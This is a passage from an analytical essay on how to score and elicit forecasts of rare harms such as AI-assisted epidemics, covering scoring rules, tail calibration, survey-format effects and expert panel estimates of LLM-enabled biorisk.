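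The logarithmic score's drawback is the infinite penalty in the top row, which no later success can offset. A common fix is to set a floor on the probability used in scoring. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, describes a logarithmic score with a floor of 0.1% and shows that it is no longer proper. The floor mainly distorts forecasts of rare events. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.2% expects a penalty of 0.0144 for reporting that figure and 0.0138 for reporting zero. Reporting zero also gives a lower expected penalty for any other belief below about 0.27%, a range that includes many estimates of the yearly risk of an AI-enabled epidemic.

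Some forecasts concern a quantity, such as a death toll, and consist of a whole probability distribution. For these the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the continuous ranked probability score as the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most z", added up over every possible z. It rewards distributions concentrated near the actual outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the distance between that number and the outcome. Because it is built from Brier scores, a fivefold error about the chance of exceeding some very high death toll again adds only 0.00014 to the penalty at that threshold.

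### What an average conceals

Evaluators usually average scores over many questions, so rare events have little effect on the result. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a base rate of 5%. Someone who always gives the base rate has an average Brier score of about 0.149. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but gives the base rate on the coin tosses, improves this to about 0.125. Another who gives the base rate on the rare events, but cuts the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.1 and appears clearly better.

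With a base rate of 0.3%, perfect foresight on half the questions would improve the average Brier score by only 0.0015 compared with always forecasting the base rate. An evaluator who cares about rare harms therefore has to report scores for them separately, or compare each score with the score from forecasting the base rate on the same question.

Calibration can also favor a less informed forecaster. In a second example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals choose one of their number as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, who include the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts does, so this forecaster is less well calibrated, even though the forecasts are more useful. The Brier score, where lower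 is better, is 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other. Similarly, anyone who knows the base rate of a harm can build a well-calibrated record by forecasting that rate every year and ignoring warning signs.

### Too few events

The more basic obstacle is that forecasts of rare harms take many years to test. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the probability of n years without the harm is 0.985ⁿ, which falls to 5% only after about 198 years. Until then, the absence of the harm is not enough to reject a 1.5% risk at the conventional 5% significance level. For a risk of 0.3%, the wait is about 1,000 years.

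The "rule of three" approximates these figures without a calculator. After n trials with no events, the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out at the 5% level is about 3/n. To derive the rule, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3. The rule is rough when n is small. For ten years without an event, it gives a limit of 30% on the annual risk, while the exact calculation gives 26%, and both are too high to be reassuring. Both calculations also assume a constant risk, which is doubtful for AI.

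Over short periods, a less accurate forecaster can easily get a better score. If the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that a decade passes without the harm. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.3% scores better under either rule than one who correctly said 1.5%, and a forecaster who said zero scores best.

The logarithmic score shows how slowly evidence builds up, because the gap between two forecasters' total penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. If the true annual probability is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 1.5% gains an average of 0.012 a year on one who says 0.3%. At that rate, it takes about 245 years for the record to favour the right forecaster by 20 to 1. Progress is also very uneven, because one occurrence of the harm shifts the odds fivefold towards the higher forecast, and it takes 133 years without the harm to cancel that shift.

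### Judging forecasters after a disaster

People often examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. Always predicting a catastrophe then becomes a good strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose an alarmist forecasts a 50% chance of a harm every year and a careful forecaster correctly forecasts 1.5%. In a year when the harm occurs, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.25 and the careful forecaster's is 0.97 (lower is better). Averaged over all years, the alarmist's score is still 0.25, but the careful forecaster's is 0.015.

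Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal with forecasts of a quantity. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve with its own centre. One forecaster knew the centre and shape of each curve, while an "extremist" shifted every curve upwards by 2.5 times the overall standard deviation of the outcomes. The average CRPS (lower is better) was 0.46 for the accurate forecaster and 2.05 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal appeared only when outcomes were hard to predict. When knowing the centre removed most of the uncertainty, the accurate forecaster scored better even on the extreme cases. Catastrophes that involve AI are surely hard to predict.

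The dilemma has had legal consequences. In 2009 an earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The scientists later won their appeals. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate for the days before the earthquake that put the chance of a large shock in the area at around 0.1%. Such a forecast can be correct and still seem wrong after an earthquake. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how such treatment teaches forecasters that exaggeration carries no penalty if the event doesn't happen, because nobody checks, and brings them great credit if it does.

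An evaluator can avoid the trap by selecting occasions according to the forecast instead of the outcome, such as every year in which the forecaster gave more than 1%. The evaluator can also score every occasion but weight the CRPS so that high thresholds count for more. With all the weight on thresholds in the top 5%, the accurate forecaster in the simulation won again, by 0.018 to 0.575. The weights have to be attached to thresholds chosen in advance, because multiplying a whole score by a weight that depends on what happened makes the rule improper. Weighting doesn't make up for missing data. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could tell a correct distribution from a wrong one, the ordinary logarithmic score generally did at least as well as the weighted ones.

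### Checking the tail directly

A forecast can have a good average score and still be badly wrong about the tail, the extreme outcomes at the end of the distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They prove that combining several scoring rules doesn't help. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about machine-learning forecasts, and adds that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

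Allen and colleagues propose two checks on outcomes above a high threshold t. The first concerns how often they occur:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t)

If 1,000 forecasts each gave a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold t, the expected number of outcomes above t is 10. If 20 occurred, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes would be 2, and the forecasts would have rated extreme outcomes half as likely as they turned out to be. For a good forecast, this ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

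The second check tests how well the forecasts predicted severity. For each outcome above t, the evaluator calculates the probability the forecast gave to an outcome no larger than the actual one, given that it exceeded t. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a cluster near 1 means that extreme outcomes were worse than the forecasts allowed. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can predict the severity of disasters perfectly and still be wrong about their frequency by any factor.

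Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts. The method that used a logistic distribution had a CRPS about 1% better than the other, but the distribution's tail was much too light, so it understated the chance of heavy rain. The other method used a distribution designed for extremes and was far better calibrated for heavy rain, although it also failed some of the significance tests. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was near the 99.5th percentile, so roughly 400 cases exceeded it.

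No comparable record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes. Thirty yearly forecasts of 0.3% add up to 0.09 expected events, so after thirty years the occurrence ratio (observed events divided by expected events) will be zero if no event has occurred and at least 11 if any has. Analysts can use the checks on related quantities with many observations, such as losses from ordinary cyber incidents, but they must assume that the largest losses follow the same pattern as other large losses.

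A forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution can pass both checks while ignoring every warning sign. To catch this, Allen and colleagues group the cases by the information available at the time of each forecast and check each group separately. For a forecast based on a warning sign, this means testing the cases with the sign separately from those without it.

### Conditional forecasts

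An evaluator can score a forecast of P(H|S) only if the sign S appears. This limit makes the shortage of data worse. If the sign has a 20% chance of appearing each year, collecting 198 years in which it is present takes about 990 years. The limit also weakens the incentive to forecast carefully. At the same 20% chance, the expected logarithmic penalty for saying 0.3% when P(H|S) is 1.5% drops from 0.012 to 0.0024, because on average four out of five forecasts are never scored.

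Under a proper rule, forecasters still do best by reporting their true probabilities, provided that they cannot influence whether the sign appears and that its appearance is determined without reference to the outcome. Voiding a forecast on this basis differs from the selection behind the forecaster's dilemma, where the outcome decides which forecasts count. However, each occasion tests only one of the two probabilities, P(H|S) or P(H|not S). The sign is a warning because these probabilities differ, and estimating the difference requires many occasions with the sign and many without it.

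The conditional forecasts that can be scored are not a random sample either. If a panel estimates the risk of an epidemic conditional on each of 50 new AI capabilities arriving by 2028, and ten of them arrive, only those ten estimates can be scored. Those ten capabilities will probably be the closest to existing technology, about which the panel knew most. A good record on them is weak evidence that the other 40 estimates are accurate, and those may cover the strangest and most dangerous capabilities.

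A forecaster can score well on questions about a policy without knowing its effect, because governments, like the company that pauses in dangerous years, often act in response to danger. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, therefore ask what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. This wording isolates the policy's effect, but in most cases there will never be an outcome to score the forecast against.

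### Substitutes for outcomes

Related short-term questions, such as those Abaluck proposes, are the most obvious replacement, but it is hard to find ones that are related closely enough. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive, and acknowledges that the gains from better forecasting methods may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

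Skill at forecasting ordinary probabilities may not carry over to very small ones, so evaluators can use short-term questions with probabilities around 1%. They then need hundreds of questions and very reliable answers. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an automated search tool decided how questions had turned out. Suppose the events in question happen 0.3% of the time, and the tool misses 1% of those that happen and wrongly records 1% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 questions, it will correctly record 297 events and wrongly record another 997. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then seem to have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than four.

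**Coherence tests** need no outcomes, and failing one means that a different set of forecasts would certainly have scored better. Suppose a forecaster gives the harm a 0.3% chance and, asked separately, gives its absence 99%. The two should add up to 100%. Raising each by 0.35 percentage points improves the combined Brier score whether or not the harm occurs. Passing the test shows much less, because two coherent analysts can disagree tenfold about the probability of the same harm. A forecaster can also become coherent by learning the rules of probability, without learning anything about pathogens or cyberattacks.

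**Forecasts of other people's forecasts** can be scored against a panel's judgement when the outcome is missing. In reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly should predict that its median will match their own best guess at the truth.

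To test the method on questions with known answers, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, for the end of the month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which were offered prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or by lottery. Median standardised errors, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each participant's whole range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61). These results are encouraging for forecasts of ordinary quantities a few weeks ahead, but they provide little evidence about probabilities below 1%.

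The theory also has weak points, most of which Karger and colleagues discuss. If forecasters expect the others to share a bias, they earn the most by including that bias in their answers. They might all settle on an easy answer, such as zero, though this is less likely if they know that at least one of them always does the work. People with private information have a reason to leave it out of their forecasts. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually discover it: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time. That argument doesn't apply to a confidential test result inside an AI company, which outsiders have no chance of finding independently. The suggested prize is also poorly suited to rare harms. It depends on the squared distance from the other group's median, so answers of 0.03% and 0.3% would earn almost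 the same. The organisers would need to measure distance on a logarithmic scale.

**Pooling many different rare events** makes it possible to score forecasts against real outcomes. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events should see about ten of them happen, and usually between four and sixteen. Two events would suggest that the forecasts were too high, and 50 would show that they were much too low. Earthquake researchers similarly divide a region into thousands of cells and forecast each one. But telling similar forecasts apart takes a lot of data. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% per cell over 10,000 cells and found that any total from 2 to 12 earthquakes was too ambiguous to favour either. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the total would exceed 12 only about a fifth of the time.

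The way organisers rank forecasters can also reward inaccurate forecasts. Some earthquake experiments used a gambling score, in which each forecaster's winnings depended on the other forecasts. Serafini and colleagues prove that with three or more competitors this score is improper and favours forecasts that differ from the average of the rest. If most competitors overstate a small risk, someone who understates it can expect to beat someone who gets it right. Rewarding only first place creates a similar problem, even with a proper score. In a contest with 20 independent events that each have a 1% chance, a forecaster who says zero every time has an 82% chance of beating one who correctly says 1%.

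Forecasts of AI-enabled harm can be wrong even when the pooled record that includes them is good. Forecasts that are too high for earthquakes can offset forecasts that are too low for cyberattacks. The events may also share causes, as when one war sets off several of them, and 1,000 questions then provide much less information than 1,000 independent trials. The organisers' choice of events can also bias the result. Paleka and colleagues note that questions written afterwards from news reports over-represent things that happened, because journalists seldom report that an unlikely event did not happen. In such a pool, sound forecasts of 1% would look far too low.

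## Experiments on how people judge small probabilities and warnings

Experimenters can study errors in judging rare events without waiting for one to happen. They can pose a problem whose answer follows from the numbers given, or ask one question in two forms that should get the same answer. Psychologists have done both since the 1970s, though mostly with probabilities well above 1%.

### Neglecting the base rate

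In Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), about 170 people were told that psychologists had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers. Half the participants heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and the other half that 30 were. Everyone then read the same short descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The average answer was 55% in the first group and 50% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds should have been 5.4 times the second's, so if 50% was right for the second group, the first should have said 84%.

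Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no description. But when they read one with nothing relevant to either profession, they went back to about 50%. If this carries over to risk forecasts, even an uninformative warning sign could make people ignore a base rate they know.

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the chance of disease after a positive result is roughly 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

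People solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the information is given as counts of people than as probabilities. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that students solved 46% of problems with counts and 16% with probabilities. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) also found that counts helped, but success rates were much lower, at about 24% with counts and 4% with probabilities.

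In all these puzzles, people are given the base rate and have to combine it with the evidence. Professional forecasters usually have to think to look for a base rate themselves. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. About 13% of countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had such weapons programmes, and nothing in the record suggests that analysts considered how common they were. Raising the probability from 17% to 90% would have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 45. The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and was not a typical country. But they could have argued openly for a higher base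 rate, so that readers could check the argument.

### Listing the ways it could happen

People also change their estimates when someone spells out what an event includes. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. The median probability for "natural causes" was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the medians added up to 73%.

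In support theory, each description of an event brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Breaking A into parts ("unpacking" it) usually increases s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. The formula implies that the proportional increase in judged probability is largest for rare events. If the support for an epidemic is 1 and the support for no epidemic is 99, the judged probability of an epidemic is 1%. Doubling the support for an epidemic nearly doubles that probability, to about 2%. If both supports start at 50, the same doubling raises the probability only from 50% to 67%.

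A higher estimate may be more accurate, as it was for the students who judged the parts, because roughly nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes. An incomplete list can also mislead people, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed in *Fault Trees*. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". When they removed several major branches, that branch's probability should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but participants raised it only to 14%. Readers of a risk report that lists three routes to a cyberattack will probably give too little weight to the routes it leaves out.

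Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that breaking an event down into untypical examples could lower its judged probability rather than raise it, apparently because people then thought about the weak examples instead of the strong ones. A report that illustrates the risk from AI with far-fetched stories might therefore worry readers less than one that only names the risk.

### Odds against percentages

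The response format can affect estimates far more than the wording of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes. Williams, in a post written with the institute, describes the 912 survey respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

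In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

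The survey changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Readers debated this under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One argued that when asked for a percentage, people who think a risk is extremely unlikely pick something near the bottom of the range from 1% to 99%, whereas odds make them think of lotteries and lightning. Another expected the examples to account for most of the drop, and the median answers were indeed close to the presidential example. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of format (odds or percentages) and examples (rare or everyday). One reader sketched a similar design.

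It is unclear which answer is closer to what the respondents believe, and many may have had no settled belief. Other surveys on AI also give conflicting results. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the tournament's own participants were probably less affected, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters should be better at converting between odds and percentages. This is plausible, but the error could still be large. The reader who had raised the problem pointed out that switching to odds might lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and specialists' by a factor of 10,000. Their median estimates for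 extinction caused by AI, 0.38% and 3%, would then become about 4 in a million and 3 in a million, and the disagreement between the two groups would disappear.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this on either group, although it would be cheap to run. Until someone does, a panel's organisers could ask for each small probability in both formats. Anyone who answers 0.3% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other should reconsider before their estimate is included in a median.

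### Ignored, then overstated

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the judgement the researcher wants to measure.

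Insurance provides some evidence that people ignore small risks. According to *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, people buy much less cover against rare disasters than against smaller and more frequent losses. Demand is low even when the price is below the expected payout. Some researchers conclude that buyers confuse a low probability with zero, but low sales alone don't establish that people misjudge the probability. The meta-analysis also mentions other explanations, such as the effort of researching premiums and risks, and a lower willingness to pay for cover against disasters that strike everyone at once.

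If Morris is right, the direction of the error depends on whether people have considered the risk. A minister who has never thought about an AI-assisted epidemic probably acts as if the risk were zero, while a panel that has spent an afternoon on it may say 1% when the true risk is 0.1%. Asking the panel for the risk "if an AI system matches expert virologists" gives them a warning sign but also makes the epidemic easier to imagine, so part of any increase in their estimates may come from attention instead of evidence. Researchers could measure that part by giving another group a plainly irrelevant sign, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and seeing how much their estimates rise.

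The institute planned to study whether strong forecasters can handle very small probabilities. Morris describes tests of whether their answers contradict one another and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. Another idea was to ask forecasters for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A commenter suggested asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a number.

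Whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001% matters for policy. Morris explains that some advocates of precaution argue that if they can't, governments should treat the lower number as if it were the higher one. The same commenter replied that the mistake probably runs mostly in one direction, since people who mean 0.000001% will often say 0.001% but seldom the reverse. If so, the precautionary rule would correct for an error that forecasters rarely make.

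Results from this project don't appear to be public yet. In an interview a year after the post, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, was still saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He added that the tournament's numbers might be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

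### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that a near-miss can make people less cautious, even though it draws attention to a danger. Participants evaluated the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions. Some read that the mission failed, some that it succeeded, and some that it escaped failure only by luck. Those who read about the lucky escape judged the manager much as those who read about the success did. In a second task, participants decided whether a rover on Mars should keep driving in dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier lucky escapes were more willing to take the risk.

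The effect of a near miss seems to depend on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. Participants who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, but they took more when the description made it look like a disaster that almost happened.

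Surviving a danger is slight evidence of safety, so it can be reasonable to lower a risk estimate somewhat. But in these experiments, people's decisions shifted in opposite directions depending on how the same kind of event was described. An AI company could accurately report one incident as either "the safeguards stopped the model before it did any damage" or "the model was one step from doing damage." Its risk staff might do well to write both descriptions before revising an estimate.

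### An hour of training

According to earlier research reviewed by Chang and colleagues, simply telling people about their biases does little, while teaching them to look for a suitable comparison class works better. Chang and colleagues tested such a course in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The course took less than an hour and covered base rates, how far to move an estimate on new evidence, averaging independent evidence, statistical models and common biases. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to the course or a control group, and each year gave them 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

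| Year | Forecasters compared | Improvement in Brier score over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 10% (probability course), 11% (scenario course) |
| 2 | 399 | 12% |
| 3 | 213 | 6% |
| 4 | 233 | 7% |

The usual summary of these results is a 6 to 11% gain from training, although the gain in the second year was slightly above that range. The gain is modest but easy to achieve, and it lasted through each nine-month season. The comparison includes only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so it measures the effect of training on fairly committed volunteers.

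It is less clear which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to record the principle behind each forecast. Forecasts they attributed to comparison classes averaged a score of 0.17, against 0.37 for those with no principle ticked (lower is better). This fits the base-rate experiments, but forecasters may have used comparison classes mainly on questions where good ones existed, and those questions are probably easier. Forecasts attributed to learning from past mistakes had by far the worst score, 1.04. Chang and colleagues think this is probably because people conduct post-mortems after bad forecasts. Because forecasters chose which principles to tick, these scores don't show how a principle would affect the forecasts of someone told to use it.

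Training also made forecasters less overconfident, which could make their forecasts of rare harms worse. Raising a forecast from 1% to 5% is an improvement on questions where events judged nearly impossible happen fairly often. If the true probability is 0.1%, the same change turns a tenfold overestimate into a fiftyfold one.

### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, uses this case to introduce a test of whether exact numbers convey information that such phrases lose.

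Researchers took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project, on 380 questions. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. The average score was 31% worse with two bins (roughly "likely" and "unlikely"), 12% worse with three, and 2% worse with seven. Superforecasters' scores worsened much more, by 40% even with seven bins.

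The lowest of the seven bins runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding changes every forecast in it to about 7%. Rounding in this bin affected the two groups very differently.

| Effect of rounding forecasts of 0–14% | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 86% worse | 32% worse |
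| Logarithmic score | 1.1% better | 7.5% better | 70% worse (not significant) | 55% worse |

Rounding superforecasters' estimates reduced their accuracy most at the two ends of the probability scale. For forecasters as a whole, rounding extreme estimates often improved accuracy, especially under the logarithmic score. Many ordinary participants evidently said 0% or 1% without good reason. Small probabilities are therefore worth taking literally only when they come from people with a record of getting them right.

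The 86% also looks more dramatic than it is. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to 0.0049. That is about 12 times as high, but the absolute difference is only 0.0045.

The data contain very little information about probabilities below 1%. Friedman and colleagues consider no scale finer than whole percentages, and for the logarithmic score they changed every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bins, each about nine percentage points wide. This is good evidence against replacing numbers with phrases, particularly a phrase that covers both 0.3% and 10%, but it doesn't establish that anybody can tell 0.3% from 0.03%.

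### From ordinary questions to one in a thousand

The tournament's organisers avoided questions about rare events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that they wanted events that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely in advance and that would be settled soon. They were answering Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it could not estimate the tails of distributions. Tetlock and colleagues say this was never the aim. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer. Nobody knew how quickly it would fall, because nobody had tested their ways of selecting and training superforecasters on tail risks.

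Forecasters gave many very low probabilities in the tournament, but often because the question was about to close. Friedman and colleagues counted 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% that people made in the last two weeks before a question closed. If a government has survived until ten days before the deadline, it is easy to judge that it has a 2% chance of falling in time. An approaching deadline doesn't make it easier to estimate standing dangers, such as the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic.

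Some uncommon events may be easier to forecast than others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes a study designed to find any topics on which long-range geopolitical forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. The study used changes in national borders and in countries' nuclear status, which are uncommon but have known antecedents. AI-enabled catastrophes have few precedents, so they are probably harder to forecast.

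The number of questions also limits what a tournament can show. Suppose a tournament had 380 independent questions, as many as Friedman and colleagues analysed, each about an event with a true probability of 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happened would be 68%. If the true probability were 0.01%, that chance would be 96%, so a season without events would barely help distinguish the two probabilities. At 1%, the chance would be only 2%. A tournament of ordinary size could therefore show whether forecasters who say 1% should be saying 0.1%, if its organisers wrote enough questions about rare events.

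The range of probabilities the tournaments covered also matters for decisions. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether knowing the briefers' record would have made him more likely to act. The 10% estimate is just inside that range. The tournaments give some reason to trust a trained forecaster who uses a comparison class and says 10% instead of 30%. The experiments so far give mainly reasons to doubt forecasts that distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. The strongest reason is that changing the response format moved the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000.

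## Expert panels asked about AI-enabled catastrophes

Many published probabilities for AI-enabled catastrophes come from panels. The organisers ask a group of specialists, and sometimes superforecasters, the same questions and combine their answers into one figure. That figure depends on who was asked, how the event was described and how the answers were combined.

### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

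The estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% for an epidemic in 2028 come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). Between December 2024 and February 2025, they surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, think-tank researchers and attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two.

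Participants considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained some capability. In the virology scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists in the first quarter of 2026, about two years before the forecast period. This scenario and several others raised the median expert's estimate by similar amounts, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

Experts probably gave similar rises because they took each capability as a sign of strong AI, so multiplying the effects of two capabilities would count the same evidence twice.

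Another set of questions assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if two protections were in place. Under the first, AI companies would keep their most advanced models' weights (the files needed to run a model) private and guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Under the second, major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Going by these medians, the protections would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI had added.

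How much the protections reduce the risk depends on what an expert assumed about them when forecasting 1.25%. If the expert assumed they would be absent, they cut the risk by a factor of three, to 0.4%. If the expert averaged over futures with and without them, the risk without them must be higher than 1.25%. It would be 2.1% if the expert thought the two equally likely, because the average of 0.4% and 2.1% is 1.25%, and the protections would then cut the risk fivefold. The conditional forecast also may not measure the effect of the policy, because governments that require screening may be more careful about pathogens in other ways.

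In a later panel, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to suppose that half of the novices in a laboratory trial completed its core tasks with help from language models. Their median estimate for the probability of a large outbreak was 1.3%, close to the earlier panel's 1.25%. The condition seems weaker than the earlier one, because those tasks are only part of the work of making an influenza virus. The estimates may be similar because most of the forecasters thought that success at the tasks was closely related to the ability to construct influenza. Panels may also give a little over 1% to any scenario in which half of all amateurs can do something alarming. Asking the same people about both conditions would help to show which explanation is right.

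### Do the panel's numbers fit together?

The 20% limit on P(S) applies to anyone who answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the test result. Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so a probability of 10% for early 2026 would have been plausible. At 10%, the two answers imply a risk of 0.17% without the test result, so they are consistent for someone who thought an early result unlikely.

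The check works only if 0.3% is the overall probability. The study's term for it is "baseline", which some participants could have taken to mean the risk if AI gained no new capability. In that case 0.3% would be P(H|not S), the 20% limit would not apply, and a 10% chance of the sign would give an overall risk of 0.42%. A chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary labels the figure as unconditional, so the check fits the question as the researchers understood it.

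The check still applies to one person's answers, but the published figures are medians. Suppose three experts answer as follows, where S is the warning sign and H is the harm.

| | P(S) | P(H given S) | P(H given no S) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Expert B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Expert C | 60% | 4% | 1% | 2.80% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

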